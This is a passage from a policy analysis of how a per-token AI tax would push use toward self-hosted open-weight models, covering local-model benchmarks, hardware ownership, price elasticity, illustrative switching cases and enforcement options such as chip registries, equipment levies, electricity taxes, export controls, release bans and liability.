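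Saad-Falcon and colleagues also counted questions rather than tokens, and hard questions tend to use more tokens. If each question the local model fails uses ten times as many tokens as one it can handle, the 71% of questions it can handle account for only about 20% of tokens.

Local models do much worse as agents, which work through many steps and use other programs. The best model Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried on a 128-gigabyte Mac completed 37.5% of a set of command-line tasks and 14.2% of a set of general-assistant tasks. It scored only about two percentage points higher on data-centre hardware, so the model was the main limitation, but the Mac took about 11 times as long. These tests covered only 245 tasks, and the researchers describe them as a sanity check.

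Local models have improved a great deal since that study. GPT-OSS-120B scored 33 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, while Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, scored 46. Qwen's 4-bit file takes up 15 gigabytes, compared with 63 for GPT-OSS-120B. So a good gaming computer can probably now handle as many simple questions as a 128-gigabyte machine could in 2025.

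In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, which was at the time the cheapest model in OpenAI's main series. The Next Web warns that Qwen reaches that score by producing a lot of reasoning text. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to draw a simple image at its default setting, it took 21 minutes and used more than 22,000 tokens.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20 because the firm has updated its index, so the two scores aren't comparable. It also reports that the model takes an average of 28.8 minutes per index task at a hosted speed of 64 tokens a second. A small desktop that produces 20 tokens a second would take about three times as long to write the output.

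Harder tests show a much wider gap between local models and the best closed ones. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a November test in which agents inspect and edit other models' weights, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 7.5. In *MyPCBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 55.4% of 184 tasks that involve using a personal computer, compared with 7.6% for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which a gaming computer can run.

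However, Qwen3.8 27B scored between the two smallest closed models on the November test, slightly below Claude Haiku 5.5 (8.9) and slightly above GPT-6 Luna (6.8). A local model may therefore be a good replacement for a cheap hosted model even if it is a poor one for an expensive model.

Companies with their own servers can run larger models, some of which come close to the best. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents follow written instructions. The open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 85.0, against 88.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Several other open-weight models scored between 57 and 60, so a company that chose the wrong one would get much worse results.

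*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) claims that consumer hardware could already handle 70% to 80% of companies' AI workloads. It bases this on an Apple computer running a 70-billion-weight model at 10 or 11 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to chat with. That speed is little evidence that the model could do the companies' work, so the 70% to 80% estimate belongs in a high case at most.

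### How many people have the hardware?

*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, estimates that the United States has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with a built-in AI chip. The country has about 270 million adults, so at most 30% could have one, and fewer if some people have two or many of the machines belong to employers.

A computer with an AI chip can run a good model only if it also has enough memory to hold it. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can't hold the 17-gigabyte file for Qwen3.8 27B. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* projects that models small enough for such a laptop would pass only 40% to 50% of its diagram tasks. Gaming computers often have too little memory as well. In mid-2025, the most common amount of graphics memory among users surveyed by the games shop Steam was 8 gigabytes.

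Far more people have a phone, but phones can run only very small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a 4-billion-weight model on an iPhone 16 Pro. It answered 38% of the questions correctly and took 37 seconds for each, compared with 3.5 seconds on a Mac.

Dunnmon and colleagues point out that these machines sit idle most of the day and argue that using them would increase the country's inference capacity by 30% to 40%. But spare capacity doesn't mean that anyone wants to use it.

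Companies can buy or rent the hardware, so whether they already own it matters less. They are more likely to lack staff who can keep it running.

### Who would switch?

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated it from OpenRouter's data by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Their preferred estimate is −1.11, so a host that raised its price by 10% would sell about 10% fewer tokens.

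A tax would probably have a smaller effect, at least at first. When one host raises its price, customers can buy the same model from another, but a tax would raise every host's price at once. Some of the measured response also came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the market as a whole to respond much less than their figure suggests. If so, a 10% tax would cut hosted tokens by less than 10% in the short run, and some of that drop would come from people using AI less rather than moving their use elsewhere.

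The response could be larger over several years, since buying hardware and changing software take time. The estimate also comes from ordinary price differences between hosts, so it can't show what happens when a tax makes hosted tokens more expensive than running a computer the customer already owns.

Companies tend to stick with a model they know. Demirer and colleagues also found that more than half of the firms on Microsoft's cloud service used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had found earlier that apps commonly used several models at once, but the later data suggest that many firms were only experimenting.

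Cheap models sometimes create new use instead of taking it from expensive ones. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI, was free in a popular programming app when it came out in August 2025. Within a week it accounted for a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens, yet use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. The students' music downloads followed the same pattern.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that hobbyists and developers' automated systems move readily to cheaper models, while companies pay high prices for tasks they consider critical. An economic model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts the same split, and also that closed-model companies will cut prices for customers between these two groups, who are the most tempted to leave. A company could also cut its prices in response to a tax. To keep a customer's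 bill at $2.00 after a 10% tax, it would have to lower its pre-tax price to $1.82.

Many individuals pay a flat subscription, so an extra question costs them nothing. A 10% tax adds $2 to a $20 monthly subscription, and subscribers who move half their questions to a laptop still pay all of it. They can avoid the tax only by canceling, which also means giving up the best model for hard questions.

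Some use could also move without customers choosing to move it. An app can send easy questions to a small model on the customer's device and hard ones to a data centre. Apple already pairs a model on its devices with a larger one on its servers, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this mix as the realistic future for AI on phones and laptops. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated such a system and found that it cut costs by 59% even when it misjudged one question in five. Savings that large would give a company a good reason to build such a system even without a tax, and a charge on each token would give it another reason.

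### Low, middle and high cases

The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts, and assume a 10% tax and a few years for people to respond. Shares are measured in tokens, and each applies only to the use left by the one before it. Some use would move even without a tax, as local models improve.

| Group and case | Task share | Hardware share | Switching share | Share that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
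| Individuals, low | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Individuals, middle | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.75% |
| Individuals, high | 85% | 30% | 30% | 7.7% |
| Firms, low | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Firms, middle | 50% | 20% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Firms, high | 75% | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| Heavy users of agents, low | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Heavy users of agents, middle | 35% | 40% | 30% | 4.2% |
| Heavy users of agents, high | 65% | 70% | 60% | 27% |

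For individuals, the low task share is the 20% of tokens from the earlier example, and the high one is close to the headline result of Saad-Falcon and colleagues. The high hardware share assumes that almost every computer with an AI chip can run a good model, which is generous today. The switching shares are guesses, set low because subscriptions are flat-rate and most people would save so little.

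The high task share for firms assumes that the claim in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* is correct. The hardware share includes firms that would buy machines and firms that would rent them, because a token tax doesn't reach self-hosting on either, unless the cloud company renting out the machines counts tokens.

Heavy users of agents have the most to gain, because they can keep a machine busy enough to pay for itself, but they also give models the hardest work. The low task share is close to the local model's result in *MyPCBench*, and the middle share is close to the Mac's result on command-line tasks. Many agent tasks include easy steps, such as sorting files or summarising a page, so these users could move part of a task to a local model even when it can't finish the rest.

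The switching share is the weakest part of the estimate. If 60% of individuals with suitable hardware switched instead of 10%, the middle case would rise from 0.75% to 4.5%. Nobody has measured how many people move from paid AI to their own machines when the price rises, because no government has yet imposed a token tax.

### A percentage or a fixed charge?

The cases assume a percentage tax. A fixed charge per token would push more people toward self-hosting, even if it raised the same amount at first. Compare a 2% tax with a charge of 50 cents per million tokens, the upper limit in Cuban's proposal:

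| Price of a million tokens | 2% tax adds | 50-cent charge adds |
|---|---|---|
| $10, for a top closed model | 20 cents, or 2% | 50 cents, or 5% |
| 30 cents, for a cheap model | 0.6 cents, or 2% | 50 cents, or 167% |

The gamer in the earlier cost example spends 47 cents on electricity to produce a million tokens. Hosted tokens at 30 cents per million are cheaper, even with a 2% tax. The fixed charge raises their price to 80 cents, so the gamer saves money by running the model at home. The charge also raises the price of the $10 tokens, but the gamer's computer can't run a model as good as the one that produces them.

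This comparison is a little unfair, because the fixed charge is a much heavier tax overall. Suppose people buy 20 million tokens at $10 per million and 80 million at 30 cents per million. They spend $224, and a charge of 50 cents per million raises $50. A percentage tax would have to be about 22% to raise as much. Even then, the cheap tokens would cost only 37 cents per million, so the gamer would still buy them.

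If half of the cheap tokens move to people's own machines, the fixed charge loses 40% of its revenue, because 40 million of the 100 million taxed tokens are gone. The percentage tax loses only about 5%, because those tokens cost $12 out of the $224. A fixed charge therefore gives people more reason to move the cheap tokens and costs the government more when they do.

Prices vary by type of work as well as by model. Demirer and colleagues found that users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing and 17 cents for translation. A 50-cent charge would raise the price by 36% for search-engine marketing and 294% for translation. Translation customers also chose the least capable models of any group, which suggests that a local model could do much of their work. Price is an imperfect guide to difficulty, though, since legal work cost only 16 cents.

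A fixed charge per token has the advantage of working even when there is no price to tax. If a company gives tokens away and earns its money from advertising, a percentage tax on the customer's bill raises nothing. H.R. 10044 is meant to address this by taxing the tokens' market value. But if an app moves easy questions to the customer's own device and keeps charging $20 a month, a 10% tax on the subscription still raises $2, while a charge per token raises less.

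### Counting tokens, revenue or users

The estimate for the whole market depends on whether one counts customers, tokens or spending. Suppose, using invented figures, that individuals make up 94% of customers, firms 5% and heavy users of agents 1%. Heavy users might buy half of all tokens, firms 35% and individuals 15%. Spending would be more even, with perhaps 35% from individuals, 40% from firms and 25% from heavy users. Assume also that the tokens that move out of reach cost a quarter of the average price each group pays per token.

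| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that move | 0.1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Revenue lost under a percentage tax | 0.02% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Customers who move some of their use | 0.1% | 1.7% | 10% |

Heavy users are only 1% of customers, but they account for most of the tokens that move, about three-quarters in the middle case. A fixed charge would lose the same share of its revenue as of its tokens, and that share would be higher than in the table because the charge gives people more reason to switch. Most customers who move some of their use remain customers, since they still need a hosted model for the rest of their work.

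Demirer and colleagues' findings on prices imply that a 10% tax would cut the use of hosted tokens by less than 10% in the short run. The low and middle cases fit that estimate, but the high case would require much better local models, several years of adjustment, or a reason other than the tax to leave hosted services.

### Bans and identity checks

Safety rules can give people that other reason, including people a tax would barely affect. Someone who buys half a million tokens a month at 30 cents per million pays 15 cents. A 10% tax adds 1.5 cents, which nobody would install software to avoid. But if the provider must ask for a passport, this customer may object as strongly as one who spends thousands of dollars. A tax mainly moves heavy users, whereas an identity check could move many light users with little effect on the total number of tokens sold.

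Age checks on adult websites show how people respond to a restriction that doesn't raise the price. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied American states that introduced these checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks rose by 24%. The study shows that many people will avoid an identity check when they have an easy alternative, though it measured searches rather than visits, and moving to another free website is much easier than setting up a model.

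If the United States banned companies from selling hosted access to Qwen3.8 27B, current customers couldn't legally buy it at any price. Those with a suitable computer could still run the model at home, and the others would probably choose a different hosted model. A ban on one model would therefore cause much less self-hosting if a similar model remained on sale.

Rules against particular uses affect a small group of customers, nearly all of whom could switch to local models. If 2 customers in 10,000 want something that every registered provider refuses but a local model can supply, both might switch. That would move only 0.02% of all AI use if they use AI about as much as other people do.

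## Which enforcement levers remain?

When there is no seller to tax or regulate, a government can still act on the chips, the data centre, the model file, the user or the results of use. These levers work fairly well on hosts and on companies that run their own models, because both have premises, accounts and a business to lose. They hardly work on a household that already has a suitable computer and a copy of a model, unless the government is willing to tax or search many people who have nothing to do with AI.

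### Chips and computers

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip. The manufacturer would report the serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report any resale, as they do with cars. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register, but nobody has set one up yet. Such a register is feasible for data-centre chips because a handful of companies design nearly all of them and customers buy them in servers that cost as much as a house.

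A server at a known location could also estimate how far away a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That would confirm that a chip sold to a company in Singapore had not gone to Shanghai, but it would not identify the building or show what the chip was doing. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The bill is aimed at smuggling to China and would not help a tax office find a server inside the United States.

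Neither tool suits ordinary computers. For one person, a gaming card or a Mac does much the same job as a data-centre chip. Americans own tens of millions of these devices, which they resell, take apart and leave in cupboards. A registry would miss most local inference by individuals unless it included gaming cards, but including them would make millions of people register equipment they use for games or schoolwork, and would give universities more paperwork whenever they bought a research computer.

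Manufacturers could instead design consumer chips to run language models slowly. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. It added a limiter that was supposed to halve the cards' speed at mining Ethereum, but by May 2022 miners had software that removed the limit completely. Mining is one specific calculation, whereas language models use the same kind of arithmetic as the AI features in games and photo editors. A limiter for language models would therefore be harder to design and would interfere with more legitimate uses.

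### A levy on equipment

Europe has long taxed equipment as a way to charge people for what they do with it at home. In the early 1960s, GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, wanted tape recorder sellers to take down buyers' identities so it could pursue people who copied music. Germany's highest civil court refused in 1964, partly because checking what people recorded would have intruded on their homes. A 1965 law put a levy on the recorders instead.

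EU law lets member states allow private copying as long as copyright owners receive fair compensation, and most fund that compensation with levies on devices such as phones, hard drives and computers. In the 2010 *Padawan* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may assume without proof that private buyers will make copies, but cannot charge the levy indiscriminately on equipment that businesses buy for other purposes.

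A government could copy this approach for AI without inspecting homes, but the tax would be crude. A 10% levy would add $300 to the $3,000 computer in the earlier cost example. For someone who runs a model on it 10% of the time for three years, the levy would come to 79 cents per million tokens, nearly four times the 21 cents that a 10% token tax adds to the hosted price of $2.08. Someone who bought the same computer only for games would also pay $300. The levy would miss gamers who already owned one when it began, although they have the most to gain from self-hosting.

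A much smaller levy would avoid most of these complaints. Germany's copying levy on a consumer's PC is about €13, and a levy of that size on 10 million computers would raise €130 million. That could replace some lost revenue, but it would not discourage anyone from running a model, so it would be useless as a safety measure.

The United States tried a narrower levy in 1992, charging 2% on digital audio recorders but exempting general-purpose computers. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player either, and people were soon doing most home copying on equipment outside the levy. A levy on dedicated AI machines would have the same weakness as long as a gaming computer could run the same models.

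Taxing companies' equipment is easier. Ramzanali lists a computer equipment tax and an AI chip tariff among the options for American lawmakers. Congress could also make the existing tax deduction for equipment less generous. A profitable company that buys a $350,000 AI server can currently deduct the whole cost in the first year, which cuts that year's federal tax by $73,500. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the first-year saving would be $14,700. Leddy reports that bills from Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner would end the immediate deduction for data centres, though Wyden's is still a draft. A similar change for all AI servers would reach self-hosting firms through the tax returns they already file, but it would also make research equipment more expensive for start-ups.

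### Cloud companies and data centres

Cloud companies could check who is renting their machines. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them to verify foreign customers and report those training large models, but it never took effect.

The Commerce Department went further in January 2025, when its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the *AI Diffusion Rule*. Under the rule's guidance, a cloud company helping certain foreign-owned customers train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether they meant to export it. The administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that the agency planned to complete the formal repeal by the end of September 2026.

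Checks on cloud customers would help with self-hosting only if they covered small rentals. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, while Qwen3.8 27B runs on one, so a threshold meant to catch developers would miss nearly every self-hoster. A low threshold would require identity checks on students and hobbyists who rent a machine for an afternoon, and would burden a small cloud company more than Amazon. Even then, the cloud company would not know what customers asked the model unless it read their data.

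### A tax on data-centre electricity

Electricity is much easier to measure than tokens. In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced H.R. 10102, which would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. According to Leddy, Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated all American data centres used in 2023. Their use has grown since, so the tax could raise more.

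The tax would barely affect the price of tokens. A server with eight B300 processors draws about 14 kilowatts. If it produces 10,000 tokens a second, a million tokens use 0.39 kilowatt-hours, and the tax on that electricity is about 0.4 cents, not counting cooling. That is 0.2% of the $2.08 that customers pay on average for Qwen3.8 27B, far too little to make anyone buy a computer to run the model at home.

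H.R. 10102 has an advantage over a token tax because it covers machines that companies rent to run their own models. The cloud company pays for the electricity whoever runs the model, and nobody has to count tokens. But a firm could put about 70 of those B300 servers, worth more than $20 million, in its own building and stay below the 1-megawatt threshold. The home computer in the earlier example draws 0.4 kilowatts, or 1/2,500 of that threshold.

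Lowering the threshold to include homes would make little sense. The person who uses that computer 10% of the time needs about 350 kilowatt-hours a year to run the model, and the tax on that would be $3.50. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours, and because the meter records only the total, the household would owe $105, nearly all of it for heating, cooling and appliances. Appliance-level monitoring could reveal more, but it would also show when people cook, sleep and go on holiday.

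Even in data centres, officials can't easily separate AI from other computing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of a search engine, whose results indirectly generate data that companies use to train AI. H.R. 10102 avoids the problem by taxing all the electricity data centres use, so the tax also covers electricity used for film streaming and hospital records. The paper also warns that companies may move computing to places with lower taxes.

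Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has approved a tax tied directly to the centres' electricity use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in America. H.R. 10102 is still only a bill, but taxes have an easier route through Congress than most safety rules because the Senate can pass them by a simple majority through budget reconciliation.

### Blocking a model's release

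A government has the most power over an open-weight model before the developer publishes it. In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the US government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under the bill, a developer could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have.

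The administration already has its own framework, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was unclear which models the framework covered, and the administration had not published it by October, which makes it hard for developers planning an open release to comply.

The courts may limit either approach. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court required such protections for films in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), ruling that a censor must decide quickly and must itself go to court to defend a ban. The Senate plan, as reported, would leave it to the developer to sue. If judges treated weights like films, that provision would probably have to change.

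It is also difficult to define which models the bill should cover. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If "most advanced" means close to the current frontier, an open-weight model with last winter's capabilities would be exempt even if it were dangerous. A fixed test of what a model can do would avoid this but would cover more developers every year, including universities and small companies.

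American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. The paper cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Blocking an American release might therefore delay public access to a given ability by about half a year.

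Beijing could do more to limit the supply of new models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both "open source" and "controllability", and argues that the government has not decided how to balance them. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials have been discussing limits on foreign access with companies including Alibaba since June. The options range from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

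### Export controls

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. American law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used these powers against an AI model for the first time, ordering Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

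The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that any business could download and run it on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. Z.ai had presumably prepared its release before the order, but the order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer a model Washington could not switch off. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after three weeks, according to *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the security company Corgea.

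The legal basis for the order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply receives none of the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the rules exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it.

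Export law fits model weights better because they are a file that someone can send, but it has an exception for published material. The Commerce Department's only rule written for model weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled certain advanced closed models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and excluded published weights. A developer could therefore need a licence to send a private copy to a foreign customer, but not to publish the weights.

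Khawam concludes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right points in the supply chain. For a closed model, that means the developer's own servers, where the weights are. For an open-weight model, the best remaining target is the supply of chips, though restricting it mainly affects large hosts and developers. Someone in Berlin who already has a gaming computer and a copy of Qwen can run the model without anything more from an American exporter.

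A government could remove the exception for published weights, but enforcing the change would burden open developers. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that they would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Corgea compares such controls to American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed, and argues that the people who obey are those who least need to be stopped. The comparison is sound on how easily files spread, but less convincing on whether the controls were worth having, since strong encryption mostly protects people and a highly capable hacking model might not.

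### Download sites and the EU's rules

Governments could require websites that distribute models to remove certain files, keep records or check users. Hugging Face, the largest, would probably comply. Casual users might then give up, but determined users would look elsewhere. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Records of who downloaded which model would also reveal a good deal to officials about researchers' and journalists' work, without showing whether any of them had run the model.

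Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban might cover publishing, hosting, business use or possession. A government could stop most domestic companies from publishing or hosting a model by threatening them with fines, but to enforce a ban on possession, it would have to find out what people have on their computers.

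The European Union regulates open models without banning them. Cooley notes that the EU AI Act exempts open-source providers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

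These duties fall on the developer. The Act's rules for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so someone who runs a model at home for private purposes doesn't have to report anything.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the EU with the United States, China and Britain and finds no common standard for when a developer should release a model openly. It proposes several levels of openness, depending on a risk assessment. For example, a developer might publish the weights of a safer model but give those of a riskier one only to vetted researchers. That would preserve some research, but it fails if any researcher leaks the weights.

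### Limits on business and government use

Governments can most easily restrict their own use of a model, because an agency knows which computers it owns and can discipline staff who break the rules. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

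In July, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the administration also wanted to limit private companies' use of Chinese models, which many were adopting to cut costs. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor who writes about AI, argues that limits on corporate and government use would effectively be a ban.

Mollick is probably right about the commercial market. The limits would effectively ban doing business with a model. A company that sells software to the government would have to remove the model from its products, cloud companies would lose their main reason to offer it, and lawyers would advise other clients to avoid it. Companies with many employees would also struggle to keep using it in secret. But people at home and foreign firms could go on using their copies.

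In November, the administration was considering a milder rule. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

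A disclosure rule costs little to run and would help customers who care where a model comes from, but checking the disclosures would be harder. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from. Officials would need to decide how much a company can change a Qwen model before it no longer counts as Chinese. A firm might also buy software without knowing which model it contains, and small firms would struggle most to find out.

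The committee's joint report with the Select Committee on China recommends building an American alternative, knowing "what is running", sharing information about threats, punishing Chinese developers that illicitly copy American models, and agreeing on lasting rules with allies. It compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove and replace. That comparison supports acting early, before companies depend on a product. But officials could find Huawei's equipment by visiting phone masts and remove it permanently, while a company that deletes a model can download it again the same afternoon.

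### Making possession or misuse a crime

Fraud and computer break-ins are already crimes, whether the offender uses a local model or a hosted one. Crimes involving a local model may be harder to investigate because no provider can hand over the conversation. Police can still follow the stolen money, trace the attack and seize the offender's computer, which may hold a better record than a provider would have kept.

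A few laws and bills go further and target the model itself. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, made it an offence to possess an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years. The offence is narrow. Such a tool has no legitimate use for an ordinary person, and police would usually find it while investigating someone for other reasons.

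A general-purpose model is much harder to outlaw. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It has not become law. A ban on possessing a model as popular as Qwen3.8 27B could make criminals of a very large number of programmers and students, and police would still need grounds to search any of them. Prosecutors would probably bring very few cases, mostly against people already suspected of something else, and universities and security researchers would probably stop using the model out of caution.

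### Liability for harm

A court can make someone pay for harm without knowing beforehand that they were running a model. If a clinic's self-hosted assistant recommends the wrong dose, the patient can sue the clinic, which has money and probably insurance. The insurer might ask how the clinic tested the model before agreeing to cover it. This gives self-hosting firms a reason to be careful even if no one inspects them.

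Liability does less to deter people who can't pay. If a teenager uses a local model to shut down a hospital's computers and causes $5 million of damage, the hospital can win in court and still recover almost nothing.

The Senate negotiators want developers to have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, but suing the developer of an open-weight model is a limited remedy because the developer has no control over what users do with it. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing. Unlimited liability for users' actions would probably end open releases by American companies and universities, but it would have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

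From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a directive that treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds an open-weight model into a product it sells is liable for defects in that product.

### Taxes on profits and spending

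General taxes collect money from the gains from AI, wherever the model runs. Suppose an insurer cuts its wage bill by $3 million a year and spends $1 million on AI. Its profit rises by $2 million, so the insurer owes another $420,000 at the 21% federal rate. The amount is the same whether the insurer buys tokens or runs its own servers, so the tax office doesn't need to know which it does.

That still may not replace the lost revenue. Payroll taxes of 15.3% on those wages would have raised $459,000, and the employees would have paid income tax too. Profits are also easier to shift to another country than payrolls. If competition forces the insurer to lower its prices, its profit may not rise at all, because the gain goes to its customers.

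A consumption tax would collect part of that gain when the customers spent it. If someone saved $20 a year by running a model at home and spent it on a meal, with 20% VAT included in the bill, $3.33 would go to the government. The United States has state sales taxes but no federal VAT. Ramzanali lists one as a possible reform, though it would be a far larger political undertaking than a token tax. It would also take a bigger share of income from poor households unless the government compensated them.

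Several groups that usually disagree about taxes prefer to tax AI through general taxes. Leddy reports that analysts at the Tax Foundation favour taxing the profits that result from AI, while those at Brookings and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy want broader reform of how the country taxes capital. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently make no profit and pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia profit from AI infrastructure and products but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Reducing those tax breaks would raise money without requiring a definition of a token.

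General taxes can achieve most of what a government would want from a token tax, but they don't make AI more expensive relative to labour. They also do nothing for safety, because a dangerous use may involve no profit or spending to tax.

### The case for protecting open release

Many companies and researchers think governments should leave open-weight models alone, or encourage them. When the Trump administration was considering restrictions in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against them. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed within days and Anthropic did not. Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), but Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. These companies all have money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone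 who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to its own closed models.

Supporters of open release argue that it lets small companies compete, lets researchers inspect a model directly and spreads defensive tools widely. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and relying more on firms that provide access to models. This approach is reasonable for hosted use, but it doesn't cover people who run a model at home.

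dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* would aim each rule at whoever controls the decision in question. It would allow a government to block a release only on extraordinary evidence, when rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. It accepts that the strongest argument for blocking is that nobody can undo a release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. A developer can do much of that before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

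The most detailed proposal for more open models is *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The leading American developers want to share information about security threats and about rivals copying their models, but they worry that cooperating could break antitrust law. The paper proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect this cooperation. In return, developers that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation.

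Businesses can't plan around occasional releases, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this is a main reason they choose Chinese models. Independent tests have found the safeguards on those models much easier to bypass. A regular supply of American models might attract those businesses and let evaluators examine each model before its public release.

The plan would also make self-hosting more attractive, because the better the free model is, the less people give up by leaving a hosted one. Some of the new use would still go through paid hosts, where a token tax could cover it. The plan's safety depends on the evaluation catching serious dangers before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

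### What each lever can reach

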